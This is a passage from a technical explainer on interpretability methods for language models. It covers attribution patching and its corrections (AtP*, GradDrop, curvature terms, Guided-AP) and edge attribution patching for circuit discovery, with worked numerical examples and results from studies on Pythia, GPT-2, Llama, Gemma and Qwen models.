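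His main defence of the method, that it mostly fails where activation patching fails too, is only partly right. It holds, for example, when a head needs one piece of information to decide what to look for and another to find it. If a prompt pair changes both, patching either one alone may do nothing, and the linear estimate misses the effect too. But in π0.5, and in GPT-2 small's residual stream, exact patching gave clear answers that the estimates got wrong.

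The estimate can be more useful than the exact result when a backup head compensates for a patched one. The exact effect can then be close to zero, but Nanda observes that the response isn't linear between the original and patched activations, so the gradient may still be large, though possibly with the wrong sign, and flag the redundant head. A researcher who then patches that head alone would dismiss it as a false alarm, so it needs to be tested together with its backups.

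Confirming a circuit requires the same kind of joint test. Attribution patching can't replace that test because it estimates the effect of patching each component on its own and doesn't measure the components' combined effect.

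## AtP*: recovering missed components and checking the largest

Attribution patching fails as a filter when it ranks an important component so low that nobody tests it exactly. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first systematic study of these misses. They found two common causes: attention weights already close to 0 or 1, and effects that nearly cancel. Their method, AtP*, adds a correction for each to attribution patching.

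The AtP* study is old by the standards of the field, and its largest model had 12 billion parameters. It estimates every effect with gradients, then uses exact runs to check the components with the largest estimates. This procedure has lasted better than the study's corrections. Zhang and Wang still begin by screening every component with attribution patching, and apply a more compute-intensive correction only where the estimate looks unreliable.

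### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

Kramár and colleagues use "verification" to mean patching components exactly, starting with those whose estimated effects are largest in absolute value. A false alarm takes one forward pass to rule out, but reaching a missed component takes a pass for every component ranked above it. If an important neuron is ranked 50,000th, a researcher who checks only the top 1,000 will miss it, and one who continues until finding it will have done much of the exhaustive sweep that the estimates were supposed to replace.

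It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Kramár and colleagues do this when they combine several prompt pairs. They want to know the size of a component's average effect, but they average the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the true effects on two pairs are 0.5 and −0.1, which average 0.2, and the estimates are 0.5 and −0.4. A plain average of the estimates is 0.05, low enough that the component could be missed. The average of the absolute values is 0.45, which is too high, but verification will correct it.

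### Saturated attention

How much an attention head copies from an earlier token depends on two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. Their scaled dot product is the attention score, which softmax turns into an attention weight. When only one key changes, its weight follows the sigmoid curve described earlier and is saturated if it lies on either flat end.

Suppose the sigmoid's input is 6. The attention weight is then 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to 0, attribution patching multiplies the slope by −6 and estimates that the weight will fall by 0.015. The weight actually falls by 0.50, more than 30 times the estimate. The head's query and key would therefore look unimportant even if the head attends to the word that the task depends on.

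The reverse patch, from 0 to 6, gives an overestimate, which is harmless. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated rise is 1.5, while the true rise is 0.50.

Weights close to 0 are saturated too. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0025, that is a rise of about 6, and the gradient at the starting point is almost useless for predicting the effect of a change that large.

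Kramár and colleagues saw signs of this in Pythia-12B when they compared estimated and exact rankings on a prompt to name a city's country. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching them greatly changed an attention weight.

The query-key fix in AtP* computes the attention weights exactly and approximates only what comes after them. For each patched query or key, it computes the new weights, subtracts the clean ones, and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. Suppose the metric rises by 2 for each unit of weight on the token in the example, and the other tokens' weights don't affect it. Ordinary attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.03, while the query-key fix estimates −1.0. The fix still linearises the rest of the network, and Zhang and Wang later found that most of the error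 comes from that linearisation.

Queries are easy to correct. Computing attention once more, with the queries from the corrupted run and the keys from the clean run, gives the patched attention weights for every query.

Keys are harder because every later token can attend to a given key, so patching one key changes many sets of weights. Recomputing them all for each key takes work proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. This can be reduced to the square because, when one score changes, softmax keeps the other weights in the same proportions. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a patch raises the first to 0.75, the other two must become 0.15 and 0.10. One new number for each pair of query and key is enough to reconstruct the whole change. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, this cuts the work by a factor of about 1,000. Correcting all the queries and keys in the model then takes less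 computation than two forward passes.

The fix brings the estimate closer to the exact patching effect, so it can't recover components that exact patching also misses. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) describe one such case, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and both carry the same information. Suppressing either token's score moves its weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if both scores are suppressed. Their method alters the gradient so that both tokens get credit.

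On Llama-3.2 1B, that method outperformed a version of AtP* in the early layers. The comparison only partly tests AtP*, because Edin and colleagues implemented the softmax correction but not GradDrop, the correction for cancelling effects. They also say AtP* ignores softmax's normalisation, but the published algorithm rescales the other weights, as in the example above.

### Effects that nearly cancel

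A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later layers can have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but the indirect effect as −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

GradDrop breaks up the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer in the model. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that output at its clean value. Any effect that runs through the layer disappears from the estimate, and all other effects stay as they were. With *L* layers, the final score is

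score = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_L|) / (L − 1),

where e₁ is the estimate with layer 1 removed, and so on. The division is by L − 1 because removing the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the neuron above is in a model with 24 layers, like Pythia-410M, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Removing that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.0. Removing the neuron's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other 22 leaves the estimate at 0.01. The sum is 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives 0.053. This is still only about half the true effect, but it is five times the original estimate and could be large enough for a researcher to include the neuron among those they verify.

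Most components' scores change little, because most layers contribute little to any one component's effect. A component's score could rise well above its true effect if large effects cancel, but Kramár and colleagues think large increases are unlikely, and verification would catch them.

As evidence that cancellation caused these misses, they examined a small sample, the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop helped most. The direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect for one, the neuron described earlier, and 5.35 times for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was missed. Two indirect effects with opposite signs could, and GradDrop would separate those as well if they ran through different layers.

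For a model with *L* layers, GradDrop adds *L* backward passes to the ordinary procedure, or (*L* + 1)/2 if the software reuses intermediate results. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop adds 36 backward passes, or 18.5 with reuse. If each backward pass counts as two forward passes, this is equivalent to 72 forward passes, or 37 with reuse, compared with about four for plain attribution patching and less than two for the query-key fix.

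### Searching without gradients

Kramár and colleagues compared gradient-based methods with four alternatives that also avoid a full sweep but use only forward passes.

The simplest method, iterative search, patches components one at a time in random order. With many prompt pairs, a more efficient version patches each unverified component on one more pair, fully verifies those with the largest average effect so far, and repeats.

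The other three patch many components together and rely on additivity, the assumption that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects. In subset sampling, each run patches a random subset, and each component has a 1% or 3% chance of being included. A component's estimated effect is the average result of the runs that included it minus the average of the runs that didn't. Over enough runs, the other components appear at about the same rate in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel.

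The "blocks" method divides the components into fixed random groups of 2 to 250. It patches each group as a whole, then tests the members of the most influential groups one by one. Pythia-12B has about 737,000 neurons at each token, so even groups of 250 require nearly 3,000 runs per token before individual testing begins. Hierarchical grouping avoids some of these runs by putting small groups inside larger ones and splitting the most influential group into three at each step.

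Both grouping methods can miss components with opposite effects, because those effects can cancel when the components are in the same group. Subset sampling draws a new selection for each run, so it will often include one of these components without the other. It also works better with many prompt pairs, since each run can use a different pair, while the grouping methods must repeat their search on all of them.

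Interactions between components make subset sampling inaccurate. If components interact only in pairs, the average error in a component's estimated effect is the inclusion probability times the sum of that component's interactions with all the others. For example, at an inclusion probability of 1%, a component with a true effect of 0.5 and interactions that add up to −20 would appear to have an effect of 0.3.

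### Tests on Pythia models

The experiments used four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the suite for studying how language models change with training and size. Kramár and colleagues tested single MLP neurons and, separately, the query, key, value and output of attention heads, always at one token position at a time. They took each neuron's value after its activation function, which leaves the exact effect unchanged but makes the gradient-based estimate of it more accurate.

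| Task | Prompt pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country of Barcelona (corrupted: Beijing) | 1 | Neurons |
| Indirect object | 1 | Attention |
| Two unrelated pieces of text | 1 | Both |
| Indirect object, with six names | 120 | Attention |
| Choose "a" or "an" before a noun | 100 | Neurons |

The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

To compare the methods fairly, the study measured the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch components in the estimated order until all *K* components with the largest true effects have been patched. Suppose a researcher wants the top 10, and the estimates place nine of them in the first 15 positions and the tenth in position 400. Full recall then takes 400 patching passes and 90% recall takes 15, in addition to the passes needed for the estimates.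 With a perfect ranking, full recall would take 10 patching passes.

By this measure, attribution patching performed far better than all four alternatives, and the corrections improved it further. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, the query-key fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components, while GradDrop recovered the neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked worst. The missed components mattered much less when the target was 90% recall instead of 100%, which shows that they were a small minority of the important components.

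The unrelated texts were meant as a harder case, since swapping them changes nearly everything the model represents. The gradient methods did only somewhat worse on them, which is encouraging, but this result comes from a single prompt pair.

GradDrop doesn't always reduce total compute. In Pythia-12B, it does so only if it saves more than 72 verification passes, or 37 with reuse. In the example above, moving the last component from position 400 to 200 would save enough. A researcher who accepts 90% recall needs only 15 verification passes without GradDrop, so it couldn't save enough in that case. In the study's overall compute comparison on single prompt pairs, which gives the first few components as much weight as the long tail, AtP* looked worse than attribution patching with the query-key fix alone.

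Averaging over many prompts also reduces the benefit, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* only for single prompt pairs. For many pairs, they suggest the query-key fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These recommendations apply to small components and to noising. On the six-name task, AtP* was notably worse at predicting the effects of denoising, and the study found no satisfactory explanation. The study evaluated the methods by how they ranked components and didn't report how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the exact ones, so high verified recall is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

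There is little later evidence on other models. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) include what appears to be attribution patching with GradDrop in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding circuits, but they have validated it only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task, not yet at scale.

### A limit on what the search has missed

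Verification measures only the effects of components that have been patched, so Kramár and colleagues reuse subset sampling as a statistical test for the rest. They set aside the components that AtP* ranks highest and calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on the effect of any other component.

Each remaining component has an estimated effect from subset sampling and a standard error, which measures how far chance could have shifted the estimate. The test asks whether the data rule out a true effect of at least some threshold. With enough runs, the lowest threshold they rule out at 99% confidence is approximately

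limit = |estimated effect| + 2.33 × standard error.

A component with an estimated effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01 has an upper limit of 0.043. The limit for the whole set is the highest limit of any component. The test for each component doesn't need to be stricter when there are many, because the result holds only if every component passes. With millions of components, though, a few will have large estimates by chance, which makes the overall limit higher than it needs to be. More runs lower it slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

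Kramár and colleagues tried subset sampling on components outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair where AtP* had missed something sizeable, the test found the largest miss reasonably early. On a task with many prompt pairs and no large misses, the limit kept falling as they added runs. The test takes relatively little compute in the second situation because it can draw a different pair for each run and doesn't have to cover every combination. Verifying 1,024 components on all 120 indirect-object pairs, by comparison, takes 122,880 runs.

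The confidence level depends on two assumptions. The first is that interactions between components are small. If they aren't, the estimates are biased in the way described above, and the limit can fall below a real effect. The second is that the results of the runs are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this tended to be true in their data, but they note that a bootstrap, which resamples the measured results instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable, though it takes more computation.

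Even a valid limit covers only the effect of patching one component at a time on the prompts tested, so an important head can still fall below it if another component compensates when that head is patched.

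## Correcting estimates with curvature or a few exact tests

AtP* computes changes in attention weights exactly but still assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly. Two studies from 2026 propose corrections for the resulting error. In June, Zhang and Wang added a term for the curvature of the metric, which they compute with extra backward passes. In October, they and Minxing Zheng introduced Guided-AP in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. This method patches a small sample of components exactly, measures the errors in their estimates, and uses those errors to adjust the other estimates.

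The curvature correction can remove most of the error, but it often takes more computation than patching the same components exactly. Guided-AP is much faster, but it improves the size of the scores more than their ranking.

### Adding a curvature term

Attribution patching keeps the first term of a Taylor expansion and drops the rest. Zhang and Wang split the dropped part in two:

effect = ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder.

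*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each number in the activation. If the activation is a single number, *H* is the ordinary second derivative and the middle term is ½M″(a)d². The remainder is at most L|d|³/6, where *L* is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes between the clean activation and its replacement. The corrected estimate includes the middle term and drops only the remainder.

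Building *H* would be impractical. The attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B output 131,072 numbers at each token, so their Hessian for one token would have about 17 billion entries. But the correction needs only the product of *H* with the vector *d*, and software can compute that directly:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply the gradient by *d*, treated as a constant, which gives a single number.
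3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is *Hd*.

This works because the derivative of ∇M(a) · d with respect to *a* is *Hd*. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed that *Hd* can be computed exactly with about as much computation as a gradient. In an ICLR Blogposts benchmark, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library, and four to five times as long for two transformers in PyTorch. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

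In the earlier example, where M(a) = 2 tanh(a) and a patch moves *a* from 0.2 to 2.2, the second derivative at 0.2 is −0.76. The curvature term is therefore about −1.5, which lowers the estimate from 3.84 to 2.33, closer to the true effect of 1.56.

For patches this large, Zhang and Wang divide the path into *K* equal steps and compute a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. With two steps, the move from 0.2 to 1.2 contributes 1.54 and the move from 1.2 to 2.2 contributes 0.10, for a total of 1.64. Each step is 1/K as long as the whole patch, so the limit on its remainder is 1/K³ as large. There are *K* steps, which gives

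total error ≤ L|d|³ / (6K²).

Doubling the number of steps doubles the computation and cuts this limit to a quarter. In the example, the error shrinks faster, from 0.77 to 0.09.

| Patch | No correction | One step | Two steps | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 2.2 | 3.84 | 2.33 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| 2.2 to 0.2 | −0.19 | −0.57 | −1.31 | −1.56 |

The second patch is harder because it starts on a flat part of the curve, where both the slope and the curvature are small. The saturated attention weight described earlier also starts on a flat part of its curve, and it falls by 0.50 when a patch lowers its score from 6 to 0. Attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.015. One correction step raises that only to 0.059, but five steps give 0.49. A single step may therefore improve the estimate only slightly for the components where attribution patching is least accurate.

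### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the later layers' response to a patch, not from the patched component. In three model families, they found that the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%.

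This comparison is weaker evidence for neurons than it looks. By the chain rule, an activation function's curvature affects the metric in proportion to the metric's slope at the neuron's output. That slope varies widely between neurons, so curvature alone would predict the error poorly even if the activation function caused all of it.

Other results in the same study suggest that the activation function causes most of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when the estimate used a neuron's value before its activation function and 4.3% when it used the value after it, although the exact effect is the same either way. The curvature correction reduced the 35% to 12%, so using the value after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did, works better and takes no extra computation.

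The argument does hold for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which goes through no nonlinear operation until later in the model, so all of the error must arise there.

### What the correction achieved

The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
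|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect-object task, five steps removed 82% of the error. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Using more steps fixed the overshoot but reduced the error to only slightly below its original level.

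The gains on factual recall were generally smaller. Five steps removed 21–23% of the error in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 6–8% in Pythia-410M, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Curvature may not be the main problem on this task, because integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the same path, did no better. In Gemma-2-2B, five correction steps and ten-point integrated gradients both left an error of about 41%. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Both methods should approach the exact effect with enough points, so when they level off at the same error, something else is probably contributing to it, such as a mismatch between what the estimates and the exact patches measure.

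The correction barely changed the overall ranking of heads, but it moved some that were near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. The head in GPT-2 small that exact patching ranked 7th and attribution patching ranked 27th rose to 12th. Its estimated effect increased from 0.174 to 0.404, which was still only about half the exact effect of 0.765. The correction also raised the overlap between the estimated and exact top 20 from 95% to 100%.

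### Flagging unreliable scores

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to predict which estimates are wrong. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

score = |½ dᵀHd| / |∇M(a) · d|.

A higher score means a less reliable estimate. For the patch from 0.2 to 2.2, the score is about 0.39, above the suggested threshold of 0.3 for flagging a component. The actual error is 59% of the estimate, and the score is lower because it leaves out the remainder.

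In the Screen–Flag–Fix workflow, a researcher estimates every effect with attribution patching, flags the components with scores above a threshold, and corrects only those. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full correction's improvement with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 can lose much more of the improvement. On Gemma-2-2B, it flagged 19% of components, and correcting them lowered the median error by 30%, whereas correcting all components lowered it by 90%.

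Zhang and Wang used the score to detect errors above 50% among heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, where it was only a moderate predictor. Its AUC was 0.70, which is the probability that a component with a large error scores higher than one without (0.5 would be chance). The 0.3 threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those with large errors, but only 36% of the flagged components had a large error. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components had large errors too. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest effects raised the AUC above 0.97.

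A more basic problem is that the score includes the curvature term, so computing the score already gives the one-step correction. The 28% figure therefore appears to leave out the computation needed to decide what to correct. Flagging can save computation only when it determines where to use additional steps or exact patches.

### Why the correction can cost more than patching

Strictly, each component needs its own Hessian-vector product, in which only that component moves, and this takes at least one extra backward pass. Patching the component exactly takes less computation, since it needs only one forward pass, and has no approximation error.

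Zhang and Wang avoid this computation by moving all components in a single product and reading off each one's share. This takes two backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of components. But each share also includes cross terms, the curvature between that component and all the others, which aren't part of its own patching effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and found that a head's combined cross terms were typically 77 times as large as its own term.

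The running times also leave little room for savings over exact patching. On the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. That is far less than the 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients, but exact patching of every head in Llama-3.1-8B should take only about 20 GPU-hours. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, although batching sped up the patches.

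### Learning from a few exact patches

On a single prompt, attribution patching's estimates for many components tend to be wrong in the same direction. Guided-AP therefore uses the errors in a small sample to decide how far to shift the other estimates. For one layer of neurons and a budget of 256 exact patches, the method works as follows.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
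2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight from each at random.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and subtract each estimate from the exact effect to get its error.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the sample.
5. Use the exact effect for every patched neuron, and add the sample's median error to all other estimates.

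The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, 0 and 0.40, their median is −0.02 but their mean is 0.066, which would shift most estimates the wrong way. The sample must also include ordinary neurons. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, shifting the estimates gave worse results than leaving them alone in eight of nine tests.

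Guided-AP had less error than spending the same running time on exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, its error was 17% lower on the indirect-object task, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. The reduction was 11–24% on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The Qwen3-32B result for indirect objects comes from only ten prompts.

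The next table compares methods on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Here the error is the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute exact effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
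| Four-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0 | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than exactly patching all 14,336, and more than twice as long on factual recall. There is little reason to use the curvature correction for single neurons on short prompts.

The table also shows that Guided-AP's improvement is small in absolute terms, because the uncorrected estimates were already within 1.5% overall. Differences this small are sensitive to rounding. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang recomputed the reference effects with a more precise output calculation, the improvement on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%.

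Whether the extra accuracy is worth having depends on the target. On the indirect-object task, exact patching of the largest estimates needed 2,416 patches to bring the error below 1% and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 patches were enough, and exact patching was faster than Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their order, so the method does little to raise an important neuron that attribution patching has ranked too low. This hardly mattered in these tests, because both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

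### Reusing errors across prompts

A component's error also tends to recur from one prompt to the next, so exact patches on some prompts can be used to correct estimates on others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang ran 1,600 exact patches on attention heads across 50 calibration prompts and calculated each head's average error. They then added that average to the head's mean estimate over 100 new prompts, without using exact patches from those prompts.

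On factual recall, this reduced the error of the mean effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, even though the calibration covered less than a fifth of the heads. Using the calibration measurements directly as the heads' average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error. The estimates capture much of the variation between prompts, so the few exact measurements only correct what is left.

The correction did not clearly improve the estimates for subject-verb agreement, and it raised the error by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. The calibration picks the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head's measured errors may come from unusual prompts and give a misleading average.

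Calibration can also guide which heads to patch exactly on later prompts. This choice depends on the size of a head's error, not its sign. A head whose error alternates between +1 and −1 has an average error of zero, so it needs no average correction, but it is well worth patching. Over a projected 10,000 prompts with 16 patches each, calibrated selection had 12% less error than patching the heads with the largest estimates on the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B, but 29% more in Qwen2.5-7B. It was also worse on factual recall in both models.

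With 128 patches per prompt, selection based on curvature (Hessian-vector products) had 31–35% less error on factual recall than choosing the largest estimates, while selection based on exact calibration patches made almost no difference.

Calibration took between 6 and 18 minutes for each model and task, and a researcher could have spent that time on exact patches instead. Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that, where the correction of average effects worked, it makes up for the calibration time after 500 to 2,700 prompts. Calibrated selection with 16 patches per prompt needs 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. The June study used at most 280 prompts per task, so calibration would rarely save time in work of that size. It makes more sense for an analysis that someone plans to repeat over thousands of similar prompts.

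### Components acting together

Both corrections aim to reproduce the exact effect of patching one component in an otherwise intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these single-component scores can identify the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the Name Movers are disabled. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

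Exact removal of one head at a time distinguished the backups from other heads poorly, with an AUC of 0.60. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of removal, did slightly better at 0.65, so making its estimates more accurate wouldn't have helped. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model.

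Their solution is to remove the Name Movers first and rank the other heads by how much their effects grow. This raised the AUC to 0.94 and took two runs per candidate head. Using gradient estimates before and after the removal worked equally well, so the method doesn't require exact patching, but the researcher has to know which heads to remove first.

Replacing the outputs of a circuit can hurt a model more than replacing the outputs of every head. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit with those heads' outputs on prompts with three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 4.75. It fell by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is replaced, so a single score for each head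 can't describe both effects.

Interactions aren't always this strong. Kadu and colleagues measured a small interaction between a Name Mover and a head that feeds it, and the interaction stayed small when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts.

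## Edge attribution patching: finding circuits from approximate scores

Component scores don't show which connections, or "edges", make up a circuit. Two methods from 2023 automate the search for them. ACDC measures the effects of edges exactly by patching them one at a time, which can take 32,491 forward passes in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass.

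Overall, EAP's circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did, even though EAP estimated individual effects poorly. Later work showed that matching a hand-found circuit is weak evidence that a circuit works, and researchers now mostly judge circuits by their faithfulness.

### Testing connections one at a time

ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the value carried by each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from the corrupted run. If the metric changes by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC restores it. The restored connections form the circuit.

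Because the removals accumulate, ACDC tests each connection in a model that is already partly corrupted. It can therefore detect that a connection matters once its backup has been removed, which a sweep of the intact model would miss. However, the result depends on the order of the tests.

ACDC tests each connection at most once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the study that introduced EAP, overstates this growth as exponential. But the tests can't run in parallel, since each one depends on the outcome of those before it, and a circuit of a different size needs a new search with a different threshold.

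### Scoring every connection at once

EAP applies the attribution patching formula to connections. For a connection from component *u* to a later component *v*,

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥM,

where *z* and *z′* are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt. The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs (three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and the final output), and combining their differences and gradients gives all 32,491 scores.

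A component's ordinary attribution score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections. If a head adds 0.6 to the metric through one later head and subtracts 0.5 through another, its own score is only 0.1, but both connections have large absolute scores. EAP ranks connections by absolute score and keeps however many of the top ones the researcher wants, so one set of scores yields circuits of every size.

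### Why poor estimates found good circuits

The 2023 study tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: identifying indirect objects, completing a Python docstring, and choosing an end year later than the start year. It measured how well each method separated the connections in those circuits from the others. EAP did best on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third.

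The estimates themselves, however, were poor on the docstring task, where they had an R² of only 0.27 with the exact patching effects in a small four-layer model. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which, according to the study, means that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two.

The slope is weak evidence of overestimation. In a least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the exact and estimated effects had almost the same spread. With the axes swapped, the slope would be 0.51, which would suggest that the estimates were too small. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outlying connections. When the study moved these gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the starting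 point exaggerated the total change.

Finding a circuit requires only that the important connections rank above the unimportant ones. Suppose four connections have exact effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01, and the estimates are 0.5, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The estimates are off by factors of 2 to 20 and reverse the order within each pair, but the two important connections still score highest. Most connections in a real model have almost no effect, so estimates can have large errors and still separate the important connections from the rest. On the indirect-object task, only six connections outside the hand-made circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

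This explains how EAP can do as well as exact patching, but not how it can do better. EAP could score higher than ACDC because both were compared with a hand-made circuit, not a list of exact effects. ACDC also can't undo a removal, so an early mistake affects every later test. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the connections it kept matched the hand-made circuit better than EAP alone, and ACDC had far fewer connections to test.

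### Circuit faithfulness as a formula

Hand-made circuits exist for only a few tasks, and they contain mistakes. Faithfulness doesn't depend on them. The usual definition is

f(C) = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(full) − M(∅)).

M(full) is the metric for the intact model on the clean prompt. M(C) is the metric when every connection outside the circuit carries its corrupted value, and M(∅) is the metric when all connections do. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the intact model on the clean prompt, and 0 means it scores no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the average logit difference on one set of indirect-object sentences was 3.80 for the clean prompts and 0.03 for the corrupted ones, so a circuit with a logit difference of 3.00 would have a faithfulness of 0.79. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out connections that lower the metric.

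A circuit can contain most of the components in a hand-made circuit and still be unfaithful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-made indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for the year task reached only 0.51.

One missing connection can break a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer is often crucial, and attribution patching is known to be inaccurate for that layer. On subject-verb agreement, EAP failed to rank this connection highly, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. Many of the heads it selected had no path from the input, and when Hanna and colleagues pruned such heads, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections.

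Part of the remedy is to build the circuit backward from the output. Hanna and colleagues start there and repeatedly add the highest-scoring connection that leads into the circuit so far, instead of taking the highest-scoring connections from anywhere in the model. Every component they add then has a route to the output, though not necessarily one from the input.

### EAP with integrated gradients

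Hanna and colleagues also changed the scores. Their method, EAP-IG, keeps the activation difference but averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · average of ∇ᵥM at the inputs x′ + (k/K)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, K.

Here *x* and *x′* are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *K* is the number of steps. With one step, the method is the same as EAP.

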